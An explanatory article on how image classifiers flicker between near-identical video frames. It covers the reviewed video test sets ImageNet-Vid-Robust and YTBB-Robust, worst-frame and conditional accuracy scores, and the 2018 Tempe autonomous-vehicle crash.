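# Image classifier robustness to small changes between video frames

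## What prediction flicker is and how image classifiers are tested

Prediction flicker is a change in an image classifier's prediction between nearby frames of a video even though the object and scene look the same. *Improving the Robustness of Deep Neural Networks via Stability Training* (Zheng, Song and colleagues, 2016) gives an early example with two neighbouring frames of a fox that the eye cannot tell apart. A then state-of-the-art neural network gave the class "fox" a score of 27% in the first frame and 63% in the second. A program that reports an object only when its score passes 50% would report the fox only in the second frame.

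Engineers who run classifiers on video have long considered flicker a nuisance, and many treat it as unavoidable. Robustness researchers, who study how well a model's accuracy holds up when its inputs change, became interested in flicker in the late 2010s. Video gave them small image changes that no researcher had made, which most of their own tests lacked.

### Classifiers, class scores and accuracy

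An image classifier takes the pixel values of an image and returns a score for each class on a fixed list. The scores usually lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1, and the class with the highest score is the prediction. If "fox" scores 0.41 and "dog" scores 0.40, a tiny disturbance is enough to reverse their order and change the prediction. The fox frames are more surprising because the score moved by 36 percentage points. That swing counts as flicker under a 50% threshold, but it might not under the highest-score rule, since 27% can still be the top score when the rest is spread over many classes.

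Accuracy is the share of test images for which the model's prediction matches the label people gave. Most models in this field were trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and specifically on the subset used for a 2012 competition. This subset, ILSVRC-2012, has 1,000 classes, many as narrow as a single breed of dog. Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, list ImageNet accuracies of 71.5% for VGG16, 75.9% for ResNet50 and 80.4% for InceptionResNetV2. All three exceed 90% on top-5 accuracy, which counts an answer as correct if the right class is among the five highest scores.

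Accuracy averaged over unrelated photographs cannot reveal flicker. A classifier that is wrong on every fifth frame of every video flickers, while one that is right on every frame of four videos out of five and wrong throughout the fifth does not, yet both have 80% accuracy.

Differences in accuracy also make it harder to compare two models' robustness. A model that labels 40% of a set of frames correctly can lose at most 40 percentage points when tested on neighboring frames, while a model that labels nearly all of them correctly tends to have few borderline cases that could become errors. A small loss may therefore reflect a model's robustness or only its initial accuracy.

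The three networks above are convolutional neural networks, which slide small filters across the image, using the same numerical weights at every position. They stack many layers of these filters, so that early layers respond to edges and later ones to larger patterns such as fur or wheels. Transformers, the other main family, cut the image into patches and can combine information from any two patches. In both families, training adjusts millions of weights until the scores fit the labels of the training images.

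Most people who need a classifier for video start with a network already trained on a large collection such as ImageNet (pre-training) and continue its training on a smaller set of images from their task (fine-tuning). In *Using Videos to Evaluate Image Model Robustness*, Gu, Yang and colleagues (2019) measured how much this improves accuracy. They trained 12 network designs to name the main object in frames from YouTube videos, with 23 possible classes. Networks that began with random weights reached accuracies between 72.5% and 80.4%, while the same designs fine-tuned from ImageNet weights reached 83.9% to 88.7%. For ImageNet models that were not fine-tuned, accuracy fell by an average of 27%.

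That last figure does not measure flicker. Video frames generally differ from the photographs that people choose to put online, because the object may be blurred, half out of the picture or seen from behind. A model can do worse on every frame for these reasons and still give consistent results from one frame to the next. To isolate flicker, a test has to compare a model's results on neighbouring frames with one another, not with its ImageNet score.

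### Three kinds of robustness test

The oldest of the tests that matter here comes from research on adversarial examples, images that an attacker has altered to cause an error. In practice the attacker is usually an optimisation program with access to the model's weights. It searches for the most damaging change within a fixed budget, and the budget defines a region around the original image, the ℓp ball:

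B(x, ε) = { x′ : ‖x′ − x‖ₚ ≤ ε }

Here x is the original image as a list of pixel values, x′ is an altered version, and ε is the maximum distance allowed between them. The subscript p sets how distance is measured. For p = 2, it is the straight-line distance over all pixel values, and for p = ∞, it is the largest change to any single value. A model is robust at x in this sense if it returns the right class for every image within distance ε of x.

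For each training image, adversarial training first searches for a damaging change inside the ball, then adjusts the weights so that the model classifies the altered image correctly. Models trained this way resist such attacks better but are usually somewhat less accurate on ordinary images.

Synthetic corruption tests also edit images, but no attacker chooses the edits. A researcher takes a standard test set, adds noise, blur, artificial fog or heavy JPEG compression at several strengths, and records how far accuracy falls. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) used 38 corruptions of this type. The method takes little work and is exact, since the same program can apply the same fog to any image. However, it only tests disturbances that somebody thought of and could program.

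Taori and colleagues distinguish both of these tests from natural distribution shifts. A distribution shift is any systematic difference between the images in one test set and those in another. They call a shift natural if the second set contains only unmodified images. One example is ImageNetV2, for which researchers collected new photographs by repeating the process used for the ImageNet test set. Another is ObjectNet, which shows objects in a variety of scenes. ImageNet-A is harder because researchers downloaded labelled pictures from several websites and kept those that a particular network, a ResNet-50, got wrong.

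With natural shifts, accuracy may fall because the new images are harder or some labels are wrong, rather than because of a flaw in the model. Taori and colleagues therefore focused on test sets whose labels people had checked. For ImageNetV2, they also cited an experiment in which humans did about equally well on the old and new images.

### Small changes that nobody designed

Most tests that use natural shifts replace one photograph with a quite different one, so they cannot show how a model responds to a slight change in a single scene. Adversarial and synthetic tests can, but only with edited images. Video provides slight changes without editing. Between one frame and the next, a hand shakes, an animal turns its head, a shadow moves or the focus drifts. These changes happen together, in proportions that no one selected. The object usually stays the same, so its label still applies. Shankar,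 Dave and colleagues (2019) conclude in *Do Image Classifiers Generalize Across Time?* that because the frames are real data, a model that handles them better is better on real data, whereas an improvement on edited images at most suggests an improvement on real data.

The largest pixel changes between video frames are also much bigger than those attackers make. Work on adversarial examples typically allows no pixel value to change by more than 16 on the usual scale from 0 to 255. Gu and colleagues measured 10,000 pairs of video frames 66 milliseconds apart and found that the largest change in each pair averaged 213. The largest change was within the limit of 16 in only 1.6% of all pairs, and in fewer than 0.01% of the pairs where a model classified the first frame correctly and the second wrongly.

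Consecutive frames can look the same and still be far apart in p = ∞ distance, because that distance is the largest change in any single value. When a bright edge moves by one pixel over a dark background, some value changes by nearly the full range. A guarantee that holds inside the usual ball therefore need not hold for the next frame. Whether adversarial training still helps on video has to be tested by experiment.

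Adjacent video frames do not always look alike. A fast pan or a passing car can change the picture completely within a tenth of a second, and an error on such a frame is weak evidence about a classifier's robustness to small changes. For later test sets, people review the frames to address this problem.

The first published examples did not include such checks. Azulay and Weiss took frames from a BBC film about a polar bear, cropped them to a square that kept the animal in view, and ran them through InceptionResNetV2. The bear's posture hardly changed between frames, but the network's score for the correct class dropped abruptly. They got similar results when they shifted or enlarged a still image by about a pixel.

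Zheng and colleagues began with image search, where a program must recognise two copies of a picture as near-duplicates. They found that saving a photograph as a compressed JPEG could move it about as far from the original, in the network's internal representation, as an unrelated picture. They used the fox frames as evidence that classification has the same instability. Their remedy, stability training, penalises a network when slight noise changes its output.

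These cases prove that flicker exists but don't show how common it is. Shankar and colleagues fairly called the evidence anecdotal because it came from a small number of videos. Gu and colleagues later measured a large collection, but they also warn that the flickering frames they print are hand-picked. The underlying sensitivity has persisted since the networks of 2016 and 2018, and *Lost in Translation* (2024) reports that modern networks still struggle with small, realistic transformations of an image.

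### The 2018 collision in Tempe

In the later conference version of their study, Shankar and colleagues write that flickering classifications have "reportedly" led to fatal collisions of autonomous vehicles. They cite one accident investigation by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). It describes a single crash, and the facts in it support a narrower claim.

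On the evening of March 18, 2018, a Volvo SUV that Uber had converted into a self-driving test vehicle was travelling at about 45 mph along a lit road in Tempe, Arizona. A 49-year-old woman was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. The car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, and from then on the software kept changing its classification of her.

| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
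|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other (unknown object) | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left of the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Several changes between vehicle and other | Changes between standing still and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
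| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, directly in its path |

The changing labels disrupted the software's predictions of movement. For each object, the system kept a tracking history, a record of earlier positions that it used to predict where the object was heading. Whenever the class changed, the system discarded that history and had to rely on a typical goal for the new class, such as following the lane for a vehicle or a bicycle. Objects in the class "other" had no goal, and the system treated them as stationary. The woman was crossing the lanes all this time, but no prediction placed her in front of the car until the last moments.

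A stable label alone would not have been enough. In the brief periods when the label persisted, the system predicted that she would travel along the left lane, a path that suits a vehicle but was wrong for someone on foot. The design did not account for pedestrians crossing between intersections. The system could have predicted her crossing from her observed speed only if it had continuously classified her as a pedestrian, which it never did.

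This case differs from flicker in an image classifier because the NTSB's timeline attributes each of these labels to radar or to lidar, which measures distance with laser light, and none to the cameras. Also, every class on the list was wrong, so the label never alternated between right and wrong. A test for frames where a correct answer is lost would have recorded a plain error here. The crash still shows the damage that an unstable label can do to software that depends on it.

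The NTSB named the vehicle operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, rather than the labelling. She sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency, but her phone had been streaming a television show during the whole trip, and she looked down for about five of the last six seconds before the crash. The contributing factors the board listed included Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks, its weak oversight of operators and its lack of measures to keep them from growing complacent. They also included the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and the Arizona transport department's insufficient supervision of such tests.

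Two design decisions about braking made matters worse. The software detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact but did not brake for one second, a delay Uber had built in for fear of false alarms. Uber had also switched off Volvo's automatic emergency braking while its own system was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 variants of the pedestrian's movement, and its braking system avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

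After the crash, Uber changed its software so that an object keeps its tracking history when its class changes. In Uber's simulation of the same scene, a newer version classified the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact, predicted her path correctly and braked in time. That version also allowed for people crossing in the middle of a block, so the simulation cannot show how much of the improvement came from keeping the history.

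## How sets of near-identical video frames are collected and reviewed

To measure how common flicker is, researchers build test sets from many videos. They take an anchor frame from each video, along with its neighbour frames, the ones just before and after it. The hard part is making sure the neighbours look like the anchor, so that its label also holds for them. In 2019 Gu and colleagues relied on the frames being close in time, while Shankar and colleagues had people check them.

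### Frames chosen by time alone

Gu and colleagues used YouTube-BoundingBoxes, a collection of YouTube videos in which people had marked objects with boxes and class names. They report that it contains 380,000 segments of 15 to 20 seconds from 210,000 videos, all showing objects in natural settings without editing or post-processing.

The researchers split the videos into training, validation and test groups, divided them into continuous shots of a single object, and picked 56,209 anchor frames at random, each from a different shot. They then took five frames on either side of each anchor at 15 frames per second, so adjacent frames are about 67 milliseconds apart and the outermost ones are a third of a second from the anchor. They trained the models only on anchor frames and used the neighbours only to measure robustness. The 56,209 anchors cover all three groups, so only some of them were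 available for testing.

Nobody checked whether the neighbour frames resembled the anchor. YouTube-BoundingBoxes has labels for only one frame per second, so most neighbours were assigned the anchor's label. If a dog runs out of the picture 0.2 seconds after the anchor, the expected answer is still "dog", and a classifier that correctly finds no dog is marked wrong. Dividing the videos into shots of one object makes such cases rarer, but it does not remove frames in which a fast pan has blurred the object or a passer-by hides it.

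### Adding human review

Shankar and colleagues built two human-reviewed sets. For ImageNet-Vid-Robust, they used the 1,314 validation videos from ImageNet-Vid, a dataset that many researchers use to train video object detectors. For YTBB-Robust, they reused 2,467 of the anchor frames that Gu and colleagues had sampled from YouTube-BoundingBoxes.

In both sets, each video supplies one randomly chosen anchor frame, and the ten frames on either side of it are candidate neighbours. If the anchor had instead been the clearest frame in each video, the neighbours would have been harder to classify on average, and accuracy would have fallen for that reason alone.

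Ten frames last about 0.3 seconds in a typical video, so the window is nearly as long as the one Gu and colleagues used but contains twice as many frames. Its length varies because Shankar and colleagues defined it in frames rather than seconds. According to an early version of their study, *A Systematic Framework for Natural Perturbations from Videos* (Shankar, Dave and colleagues, 2019), frame rates in ImageNet-Vid range from 9 to 59 per second, so ten frames can last from 0.17 to 1.1 seconds. But 89% of the videos in the final set run at 25, 29 or 30 frames per second.

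ImageNet-Vid labels every object from its 30 classes in every frame, but YouTube-BoundingBoxes (YTBB) gives only one class per labelled frame, even if other objects on the class list are visible. Before frames were compared, reviewers therefore inspected each YTBB anchor by itself and added the missing classes. They changed the labels of 834 anchors, 41% of those in the final set. These labels were mostly incomplete rather than false, but an incomplete label can make correct predictions look like flicker. If a frame shows a cat and a dog but the label lists only the cat, a model that predicts "cat" and then "dog" seems to have made an error, although both predictions are right. The unreviewed set of Gu and colleagues also comes from YTBB and has the same problem.

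Four expert reviewers then looked at the pairs, each made up of an anchor and one candidate neighbour, and judged whether the label was correct and whether the two frames were similar. They saw one pair at a time because people can miss large changes when they watch a video or look over a group of pictures, an effect called change blindness.

Reviewers were instructed to mark a pair of frames as dissimilar if they saw significant motion or a significant change in background or blur, and to record the reason as one of these or "other". A pair also counted as dissimilar if only one frame showed a distinctive feature of the object, such as a dog's face. Reviewers who could not decide marked the pair as unsure.

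In a second round, all four reviewers looked together at every pair that someone had marked as dissimilar, wrongly labelled or unsure. They kept a pair only if at least three of them called it similar.

Other reviewers could overrule a first-round rejection, but nobody rechecked the pairs that were accepted. In the early version of the study, four reviewers each handled 6,500 ImageNet-Vid pairs. That adds up to almost exactly the number of pairs in the set, so evidently only one person judged each pair in the first round, and a bad pair stayed in if that person accepted it. Shankar and colleagues partly made up for this by telling reviewers to lean towards "dissimilar" when a distinctive feature was visible in only one frame.

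People, not a classifier, decided which frames to keep. This avoids a problem with ImageNet-A, which is hardest for the network used to filter it and for related networks.

### How many frames passed

| | Unreviewed YouTube set | ImageNet-Vid-Robust | YTBB-Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchors before review | 56,209 | 1,314 | 2,467 |
| Anchors kept | No review | 1,109 (84%) | 2,030 (82%) |
| Pairs before review | No review | 26,029 | 45,631 |
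| Pairs kept | No review | 21,070 (81%) | 36,827 (81%) |
| Anchors with new labels | None | None | 834 |
| Most neighbours per anchor | 10 | 20 | 20 |

Review removed about a fifth of the pairs in each dataset, but the anchors that remained lost few of their neighbours. In ImageNet-Vid-Robust, anchors had an average of 19.8 candidates before review, and those that passed have an average of 19.0 neighbours. In YTBB-Robust, the average went from 18.5 to 18.1. If the discarded anchors had a typical number of candidates, more than four fifths of the rejected pairs were removed along with their anchor's whole set. Most losses therefore came from problems with the anchor or the entire clip, such as a wrong label or heavy blur, rather than from a single odd frame. The review lowered the measured accuracy drop by only one to two percentage points.

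Some classes are very small. Zebras appear in 24 of the anchors that Gu and colleagues sampled, and only four of these are in YTBB-Robust, so a single error there changes the accuracy for the class by 25 percentage points.

Many descriptions of the two sets give a total of 57,897 images. This is the number of pairs that passed review (21,070 + 36,827), so it includes the neighbour frames but not the 3,139 anchors. With the anchors, the total is 61,036.

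The totals differ in earlier versions of the paper. The workshop text of *A Systematic Framework for Natural Perturbations from Videos* lists 22,668 images in 1,145 sets for ImageNet-Vid-Robust alone, and a later draft lists 22,178 images in 1,109 sets. The later draft's image total is within one of the sum of neighbours and anchors in the final version, so the early totals evidently included the anchors. Comparing results requires knowing which version a paper used, since the number of sets fell by 36 between the two drafts.

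Taori and colleagues give the sizes of the video test sets as 1,109 images for ImageNet-Vid-Robust and 2,530 for YTBB. The first figure is the number of anchors kept, so the second should be 2,030, the number kept for YTBB. The figure of 2,530 cannot come from an earlier stage of the review, because only 2,467 anchors went into it. The most likely explanation is an error in one digit.

### From 1,000 narrow classes to 30 or 22 broad ones

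A model trained on ImageNet chooses among 1,000 classes, while the video sets use broader labels such as "dog" or "bear". Shankar and colleagues match the two using WordNet, an English database that groups nouns into broader and narrower categories. A Siberian husky is a kind of dog, so "husky" is a correct answer for a frame labeled "dog". Matched this way, the 30 classes of ImageNet-Vid cover 293 ImageNet classes, and the 22 usable classes of YouTube-BoundingBoxes cover 229.

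This mapping lets researchers test existing ImageNet models without retraining them. *Representation learning from videos in-the-wild* (2020), for example, scored its models on both video sets and on still-image tests such as ObjectNet.

There is more than one way to turn 1,000 scores into 30. *Test-Time Training with Self-Supervision for Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2019) calls the rule of Shankar and colleagues a "max-conversion function", which implies that each broad class takes the highest score among its narrow classes. Suppose a model gives 0.30 to Siberian husky and 0.25 to malamute, both dog breeds, and 0.35 to red fox. Under the maximum rule, "dog" scores 0.30 and "fox" 0.35, so the prediction is "fox". If the scores were added instead, "dog" would score 0.55 and be the prediction. The maximum rule thus puts a model that divides its score among many breeds at a disadvantage,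 and a small shift in score from one breed to another can decide whether "dog" wins.

The mapping also hides some changes. If the top class switches from husky to malamute in the next frame, the broad prediction remains "dog" and the test records no error, though the change would matter to someone who needs to know the breed. The final prediction must also be one of the 30 broad classes, so the 707 ImageNet classes outside those groups can never be chosen. A model that gives its highest score to "teapot" for a frame of a dog can therefore still pass.

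Papers give different numbers of classes for the YouTube data, mostly because they count different things. *YouTube-BoundingBoxes* (2017), which introduced the collection, has 23 object classes and an extra label, "NONE". Taori and colleagues mention 24 classes, which includes that label. Gu and colleagues trained their models on 23 classes. Shankar and colleagues dropped "skateboard" because it has no counterpart in ImageNet, leaving 22. The remaining YTBB classes match ImageNet categories only loosely, and Taori and colleagues suspect that this makes results on YTBB-Robust noisier.

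Some frames have several correct labels because they show several objects. The workshop version of ImageNet-Vid-Robust had 1,578 such frames, or 7%. Shankar and colleagues count a prediction as correct if it matches any of the frame's labels. This is fair to a classifier that can give only one answer, but it also makes these frames easier. If a model alternates between "dog" and "cat" while both animals stay in view, every prediction counts as correct, even though a program using those predictions to follow the dog would lose it in every other frame.

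### What the similarity judgement guarantees

At least one trained person judged each pair in the reviewed sets to be correctly labeled, with no significant motion or change in background or blur. "Significant" has no numerical threshold, and the pixels can still differ greatly, as they did in the frame pairs that Gu and colleagues measured.

Reviewers compared each neighbour only with the anchor. The frames ten steps before and after the anchor can each resemble it but look noticeably different from each other, for instance when an animal slowly turns its head. The sets are therefore better suited to comparing frames with the anchor than to comparing any two frames.

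A defect that runs through a whole clip can also pass review, because it does not make the frames differ. *Test-Time Training with Self-Supervision* describes a method that trains a network to tell which way up an image is. The method brought no improvement on the airplane frames of ImageNet-Vid-Robust. Most of the airplane frames that the researchers looked at had black margins on two sides, which reveal the orientation. Such margins do not affect similarity, and reviewers checked only for changes between frames and for correct labels, not for everything that might influence a network.

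Reviewers also deliberately removed fast pans, sudden blur and objects that turn away, all of which a camera on a car or a phone would record. As a result, the sets change less from frame to frame than ordinary video. They can show whether models fail on small changes, but error rates on them don't estimate how often a classifier will fail in use.

How people would do on the same task is unknown. Gu and colleagues cite evidence that human vision copes well with distorted images, but that evidence comes from synthetic distortions of colour and noise. Shankar and colleagues do not report how often their four reviewers agreed, and the reviewers had an easier task than the models. They saw two frames and a proposed label and only had to confirm the label, while a classifier sees one frame and must name the object. Neither group showed people single frames and asked them to name the object, which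 would have measured how many neighbours people get wrong after getting the anchor right. An accuracy drop of zero is a reasonable goal for a model, but nobody has shown that people would reach it on these frames.

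## Two ways to score consistency across frames

Researchers must combine a model's predictions on an anchor frame and its checked neighbours, about twenty frames, into one score. Shankar and colleagues count the whole set as wrong if the model misclassifies any neighbour. Gu and colleagues score each neighbour separately, measuring how often the model classifies it correctly when it has also classified the anchor correctly. The same predictions can score 40% under the first rule and 97% under the second, and this choice of rule explains most of the disagreement between the two groups about how fragile classifiers are.

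### Worst-frame accuracy

Suppose a test set has n anchor frames, a₁ to aₙ, with labels y₁ to yₙ. Let f(x) be the class that the model predicts for image x, and let L be 0 for a correct prediction and 1 for a wrong one. Anchor accuracy is ordinary accuracy on the anchors:

anchor accuracy = 1 − (1/n) Σᵢ L(f(aᵢ), yᵢ)

For worst-frame accuracy, Shankar and colleagues replace each anchor with the neighbour on which the model does worst:

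worst-frame accuracy = 1 − (1/n) Σᵢ max{ L(f(b), yᵢ) : b ∈ Nₖ(aᵢ) }

Nₖ(aᵢ) is the set of frames within k positions of the anchor that reviewers judged similar to it. L is always 0 or 1, so one wrong neighbour makes the maximum 1. A model that gets 19 of 20 neighbours right scores zero for that set, as does a model that gets none right. The papers call this score pm-k, for "plus or minus k", and the main results use k = 10.

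Shankar and colleagues point out that worst-frame accuracy would be identical to robustness inside an ℓp ball if Nₖ(aᵢ) contained every image within distance ε of the anchor. A ball contains far too many images to test, so an attack program searches for damaging ones and may miss some. A tester can run a model on all 20 neighbours, so worst-frame accuracy is exact for the frames in the set, but it doesn't guarantee the model's accuracy on other views the camera might have recorded.

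Shankar and colleagues report that sets in the early version of ImageNet-Vid-Robust contain between 1 and 20 neighbours per anchor, with a median of 20. A model has one chance to fail in the smallest sets and 20 in the largest, but each set counts as one outcome regardless of size. The 21,070 reviewed neighbours in the final version yield 1,109 outcomes, and the 95% confidence interval around a typical accuracy extends about three percentage points either way.

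Shankar and colleagues adapted the score to object detectors, which must also draw a box around each object. The standard measure for detectors, mean average precision (mAP), combines the share of boxes that are correct with the share of objects the detector finds, averaged over classes. In each set, the researchers pick the neighbour with the lowest average precision for the classes present in it, then compute mAP over the chosen frames. Because mAP pools boxes from all images, choosing frames one by one does not necessarily produce the lowest possible mAP.

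### Conditional accuracy

Gu and colleagues define robustness as a conditional probability:

conditional accuracy = P( f(d(x)) = y | f(x) = y )

Here x is the anchor, y is its label, and d is a change to the image, in this case a step to the frame a fixed time away. The score is the share of correctly classified anchors for which the model also classifies that frame correctly. The researchers measured it at five time gaps, from a fifteenth to a third of a second, and averaged the five values when they needed one number per model. The same formula works for synthetic changes, where d is added noise or a shift in colour.

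They chose a conditional score because the more obvious score, a difference in accuracy, doesn't measure inconsistency between video frames. Researchers who test synthetic corruptions often subtract a model's accuracy on the edited images from its accuracy on the originals. But a randomly chosen video frame (the anchor) is on average no easier to classify than its neighbours, so the difference is close to zero however often the model's predictions change between them.

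A classifier that is right on every odd frame of a video and wrong on every even one has 50% accuracy on both anchors and neighbours, so subtracting one from the other shows no loss. Its conditional accuracy one frame away is 0%, which reveals the flicker. Two frames away, its conditional accuracy is 100%, because the score covers only frames at exactly that distance. Its worst-frame accuracy over ten frames either side is 0%.

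Conditional accuracy also depends on how accurate the model is to begin with. Let p be its accuracy on anchors and on neighbours alike. The model gets a share 1 − p of the neighbours wrong, and in the worst case every one of these errors falls next to a correctly classified anchor. Conditional accuracy can therefore be no lower than

1 − (1 − p)/p = 2 − 1/p

Gu and colleagues found that more accurate models had higher conditional accuracy and concluded that such models are more robust. Part of that correlation may be arithmetic, because the lowest possible conditional accuracy rises with ordinary accuracy. The networks they fine-tuned from ImageNet weights ranged in accuracy from 83.9% to 88.7%. If accuracy is the same on both frames, this minimum rises from 80.8% to 87.3% over that range. Separating this arithmetic effect from robustness requires a measure such as effective robustness, which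 compares a model with others of equal ordinary accuracy.

### How the spread of errors changes each score

Worst-frame accuracy depends on how errors are spread as well as on how many there are. Suppose a model classifies 97% of all frames correctly and every anchor has 20 neighbours. If the errors fill 3% of the videos from start to finish, the model passes all the remaining sets and its worst-frame accuracy is 97%. If instead each frame has an independent 3% chance of being wrong, the model passes a set only when it gets all 20 frames right, which has a probability of 0.97²⁰, or about 54%.

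Conditional accuracy changes much less between these cases. It is 100% when the errors fill whole videos, because every correct anchor then has only correct neighbours, and 97% when the errors fall independently. Shankar and colleagues give two examples with the same conditional accuracy but very different worst-frame accuracy. The last two rows of the table show such a pair, with all anchors correct and 3% of the neighbours wrong at each distance.

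| Where the errors fall | Anchor accuracy | Conditional accuracy | Worst-frame accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every frame of 3% of the videos | 97% | 100% | 97% |
| 3% of all frames, independently | 97% | 97% | 54% |
| All 20 neighbours in 3% of the sets | 100% | 97% | 97% |
| One neighbour in each of 60% of the sets | 100% | 97% | 40% |

Errors cluster strongly within sets of neighbouring frames. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet classifies 67.5% of the anchors in ImageNet-Vid-Robust correctly. If it were equally accurate on neighbours and its errors were independent, it would classify every frame correctly in only about 0.06% of sets (0.675^19), but its actual worst-frame accuracy is 52.5%. Most of its errors must therefore fall in sets where it gets other frames wrong too, as expected when an animal is in an odd pose or half hidden throughout a clip.

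Worst-frame accuracy also depends on the number of neighbours. With ten per anchor instead of 20, the independent case above would give 0.97¹⁰, or about 74%, although the model is no better. Worst-frame accuracies are therefore not comparable between test sets with different numbers of neighbours, even if the sets cover the same length of time.

### What the accuracy drop is made of

The accuracy drop is anchor accuracy minus worst-frame accuracy. It is tempting to read a fall from 67.5% to 52.5% as 15% of sets in which the model loses a correct answer. The true share is at least that large, for a reason that appears once the two accuracies are split up. Sets where the model gets the anchor and all neighbours right count towards both accuracies and cancel out in the subtraction. What remains is:

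accuracy drop = (share of sets with the anchor right and some neighbour wrong) − (share of sets with the anchor wrong and all neighbours right)

For the ResNet-50, therefore, at least 15.0% of all sets have an anchor that the model classifies correctly and a neighbour that it misclassifies. The anchor is correct in 67.5% of sets, so at least 15.0/67.5, or 22%, of the correctly classified anchors have a neighbour that the model misclassifies.

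The random choice of anchors suggests that the true figure is not much higher. A set reduces the drop when the model gets the anchor wrong but the ten frames on either side right. If the random draw had picked any of those 20 frames as the anchor instead, the set would have had a correct anchor and a failing neighbour. Each of those frames can lie within ten positions of at most two such isolated errors, so sets that reduce the drop should be at most a tenth as common as sets with a correct anchor and a failing neighbour, apart from the effects of chance, the ends of videos and the frames that reviewers removed. That puts the ResNet-50's share between 22% and about 25%.

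This calculation assumes that the anchor is not one of its own neighbours. Shankar and colleagues define the neighbours as a subset of the 2k frames adjacent to the anchor, and a window of k frames on each side has 2k members only if the anchor is left out. If a scoring program included the anchor, no set with a wrong anchor could pass, and the share of correct anchors with a failing neighbour would be exactly 22%. The share is at least 22% in both cases.

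In August 2021, the maintainers of *imagenet testbed*, the public code and results behind the study by Taori and colleagues, corrected its accuracies for YTBB-Robust. A small bug in the scoring code had produced erratic values for certain models. Accuracies copied before then may be wrong.

Dividing the drop by anchor accuracy also helps compare models that differ in accuracy. A model that falls from 80% to 64% drops 16 percentage points, twice as many as one that falls from 40% to 32%, but both lose at least a fifth of the anchor frames they classified correctly. The smaller drop is therefore not evidence of greater robustness.

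### Why losses of 3% and of 10 to 16 points are compatible

In the early version of their study, Shankar and colleagues wrote that Gu and colleagues had observed a loss of around 3%, though Gu and colleagues do not state that figure in their text. Shankar and colleagues found median drops of 16 points on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and 10 points on YTBB-Robust, whose anchors come from the same collection that Gu and colleagues sampled. They attribute the gap mainly to Gu and colleagues' milder score, and the numbers support this explanation.

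The closest match between the two studies is a ResNet-50 that Shankar and colleagues fine-tuned on the training anchors of Gu and colleagues. It classifies 91.4% of the anchors in YTBB-Robust correctly and has a worst-frame accuracy of 82.0%. The drop of 9.4 points means that at least 10% of its correct anchors have a failing neighbour. Anchors in this set have about 18 neighbours on average. Suppose 3% of correct anchors fail at each of 18 positions. The share with at least one failing neighbour could then be anywhere from 3%, if the same anchors fail every time, to 54%, if different anchors fail each time. A share slightly above 10% is within this range, so a model can lose 3% by one score and 9 points by the other.

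Training explains part of the remaining difference. Gu and colleagues trained all their models on the video task, whereas most models in the other study were trained only on ImageNet photographs. ResNet-50's accuracy drops by 13.2 points on YTBB-Robust without fine-tuning and by 9.4 points with it.

Other differences between the studies explain little or should have had the opposite effect. The time windows are about the same length, and human review should have made the drop on YTBB-Robust smaller than on the unreviewed frames. The early version also suggested that the YouTube collection was unusually easy because its makers had filtered the videos with convolutional networks. That may help explain why the drop is smaller on YTBB-Robust than on ImageNet-Vid-Robust, but it cannot explain why two groups got such different results from the same collection.

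Shankar and colleagues also computed the conditional score for their own models on both reviewed sets, at increasing distances from the anchor. They concluded that the score measures robustness differently across models because it leaves out anchors that the model gets wrong and checks only one exact distance at a time.

They also plotted worst-frame accuracy against k. This curve can only fall or stay level, because each larger window contains all the frames of the smaller one. It falls both because a larger k gives the model more frames to fail on and because the added frames are farther from the anchor, where the researchers found errors to be more frequent. Conditional accuracy is better for measuring how quickly errors increase with time, because the number of frames stays the same at every distance. Gu and colleagues used it this way and found that a model is more likely to classify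 both frames of a pair correctly when they are closer together in time.

### Does the worst of 20 frames exaggerate the problem?

The ResNet-50 classifies about two thirds of individual frames correctly, although its worst-frame accuracy is only 52.5%. Worst-frame accuracy understates how often the model is right on ordinary video, which isn't made up only of the model's worst frames. Average accuracy is a better measure for tagging a video archive or counting the animals at a waterhole, because a single bad frame among 20 good ones does little harm there. A program that works on finished recordings can also smooth its predictions, for example by giving each frame the most common class predicted for the frames around it.

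Shankar and colleagues reply that smoothing is much less effective on live video and causes a delay. A live program can use only past frames. If it takes a majority vote over the latest five frames at 30 frames per second, a real change takes three frames, or a tenth of a second, to alter the result. A car travelling at 45 mph covers two metres in that time. Other programs act on a single prediction, such as an alarm that sounds as soon as one frame shows a person.

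For uses like these, scoring the worst of 20 frames may even be too lenient. The ten frames on either side span about two thirds of a second, while the videos used to build ImageNet-Vid-Robust have a median length of 12 seconds. A program that needs every frame of a clip classified correctly will fail more often than the score suggests.

The objection is valid when people read worst-frame accuracy as an error rate, but it is no reason to drop the score for tasks that depend on every frame. Neither score measures how long an error lasts, which is a more serious problem. A set fails whether it has one wrong frame or ten in a row, but a five-frame vote corrects only the single wrong frame. An engineer who plans to smooth predictions needs to know how long errors typically last, and would have to work that out from the individual predictions.

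### Flip rate

Flicker can also be counted without checking whether any prediction is correct. The flip rate of a video is the share of consecutive frame pairs in which the predicted class changes. For a video with T frames, x₁ to x_T:

flip rate = (number of frames t from 1 to T − 1 with f(xₜ₊₁) ≠ f(xₜ)) / (T − 1)

If a model predicts "fox" on one middle frame of a 21-frame video of a dog and "dog" on the rest, its prediction changes twice across the 20 pairs of consecutive frames, a flip rate of 10%. The flip rate is the same if it predicts "fox" on ten middle frames in a row, but rises to 100% if the prediction alternates on every frame. Worst-frame accuracy is zero in all three cases as long as one of the wrong frames is a neighbour. Flip rate therefore adds information about how often the prediction changes, but not about how long an error lasts.

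Flip rate needs no labels, so an engineer can compute it on any amount of raw footage, including video from the camera the model will use. It also counts changes from one wrong class to another, such as those in the Tempe crash. Both accuracy scores are the same for these changes as for a constant error.

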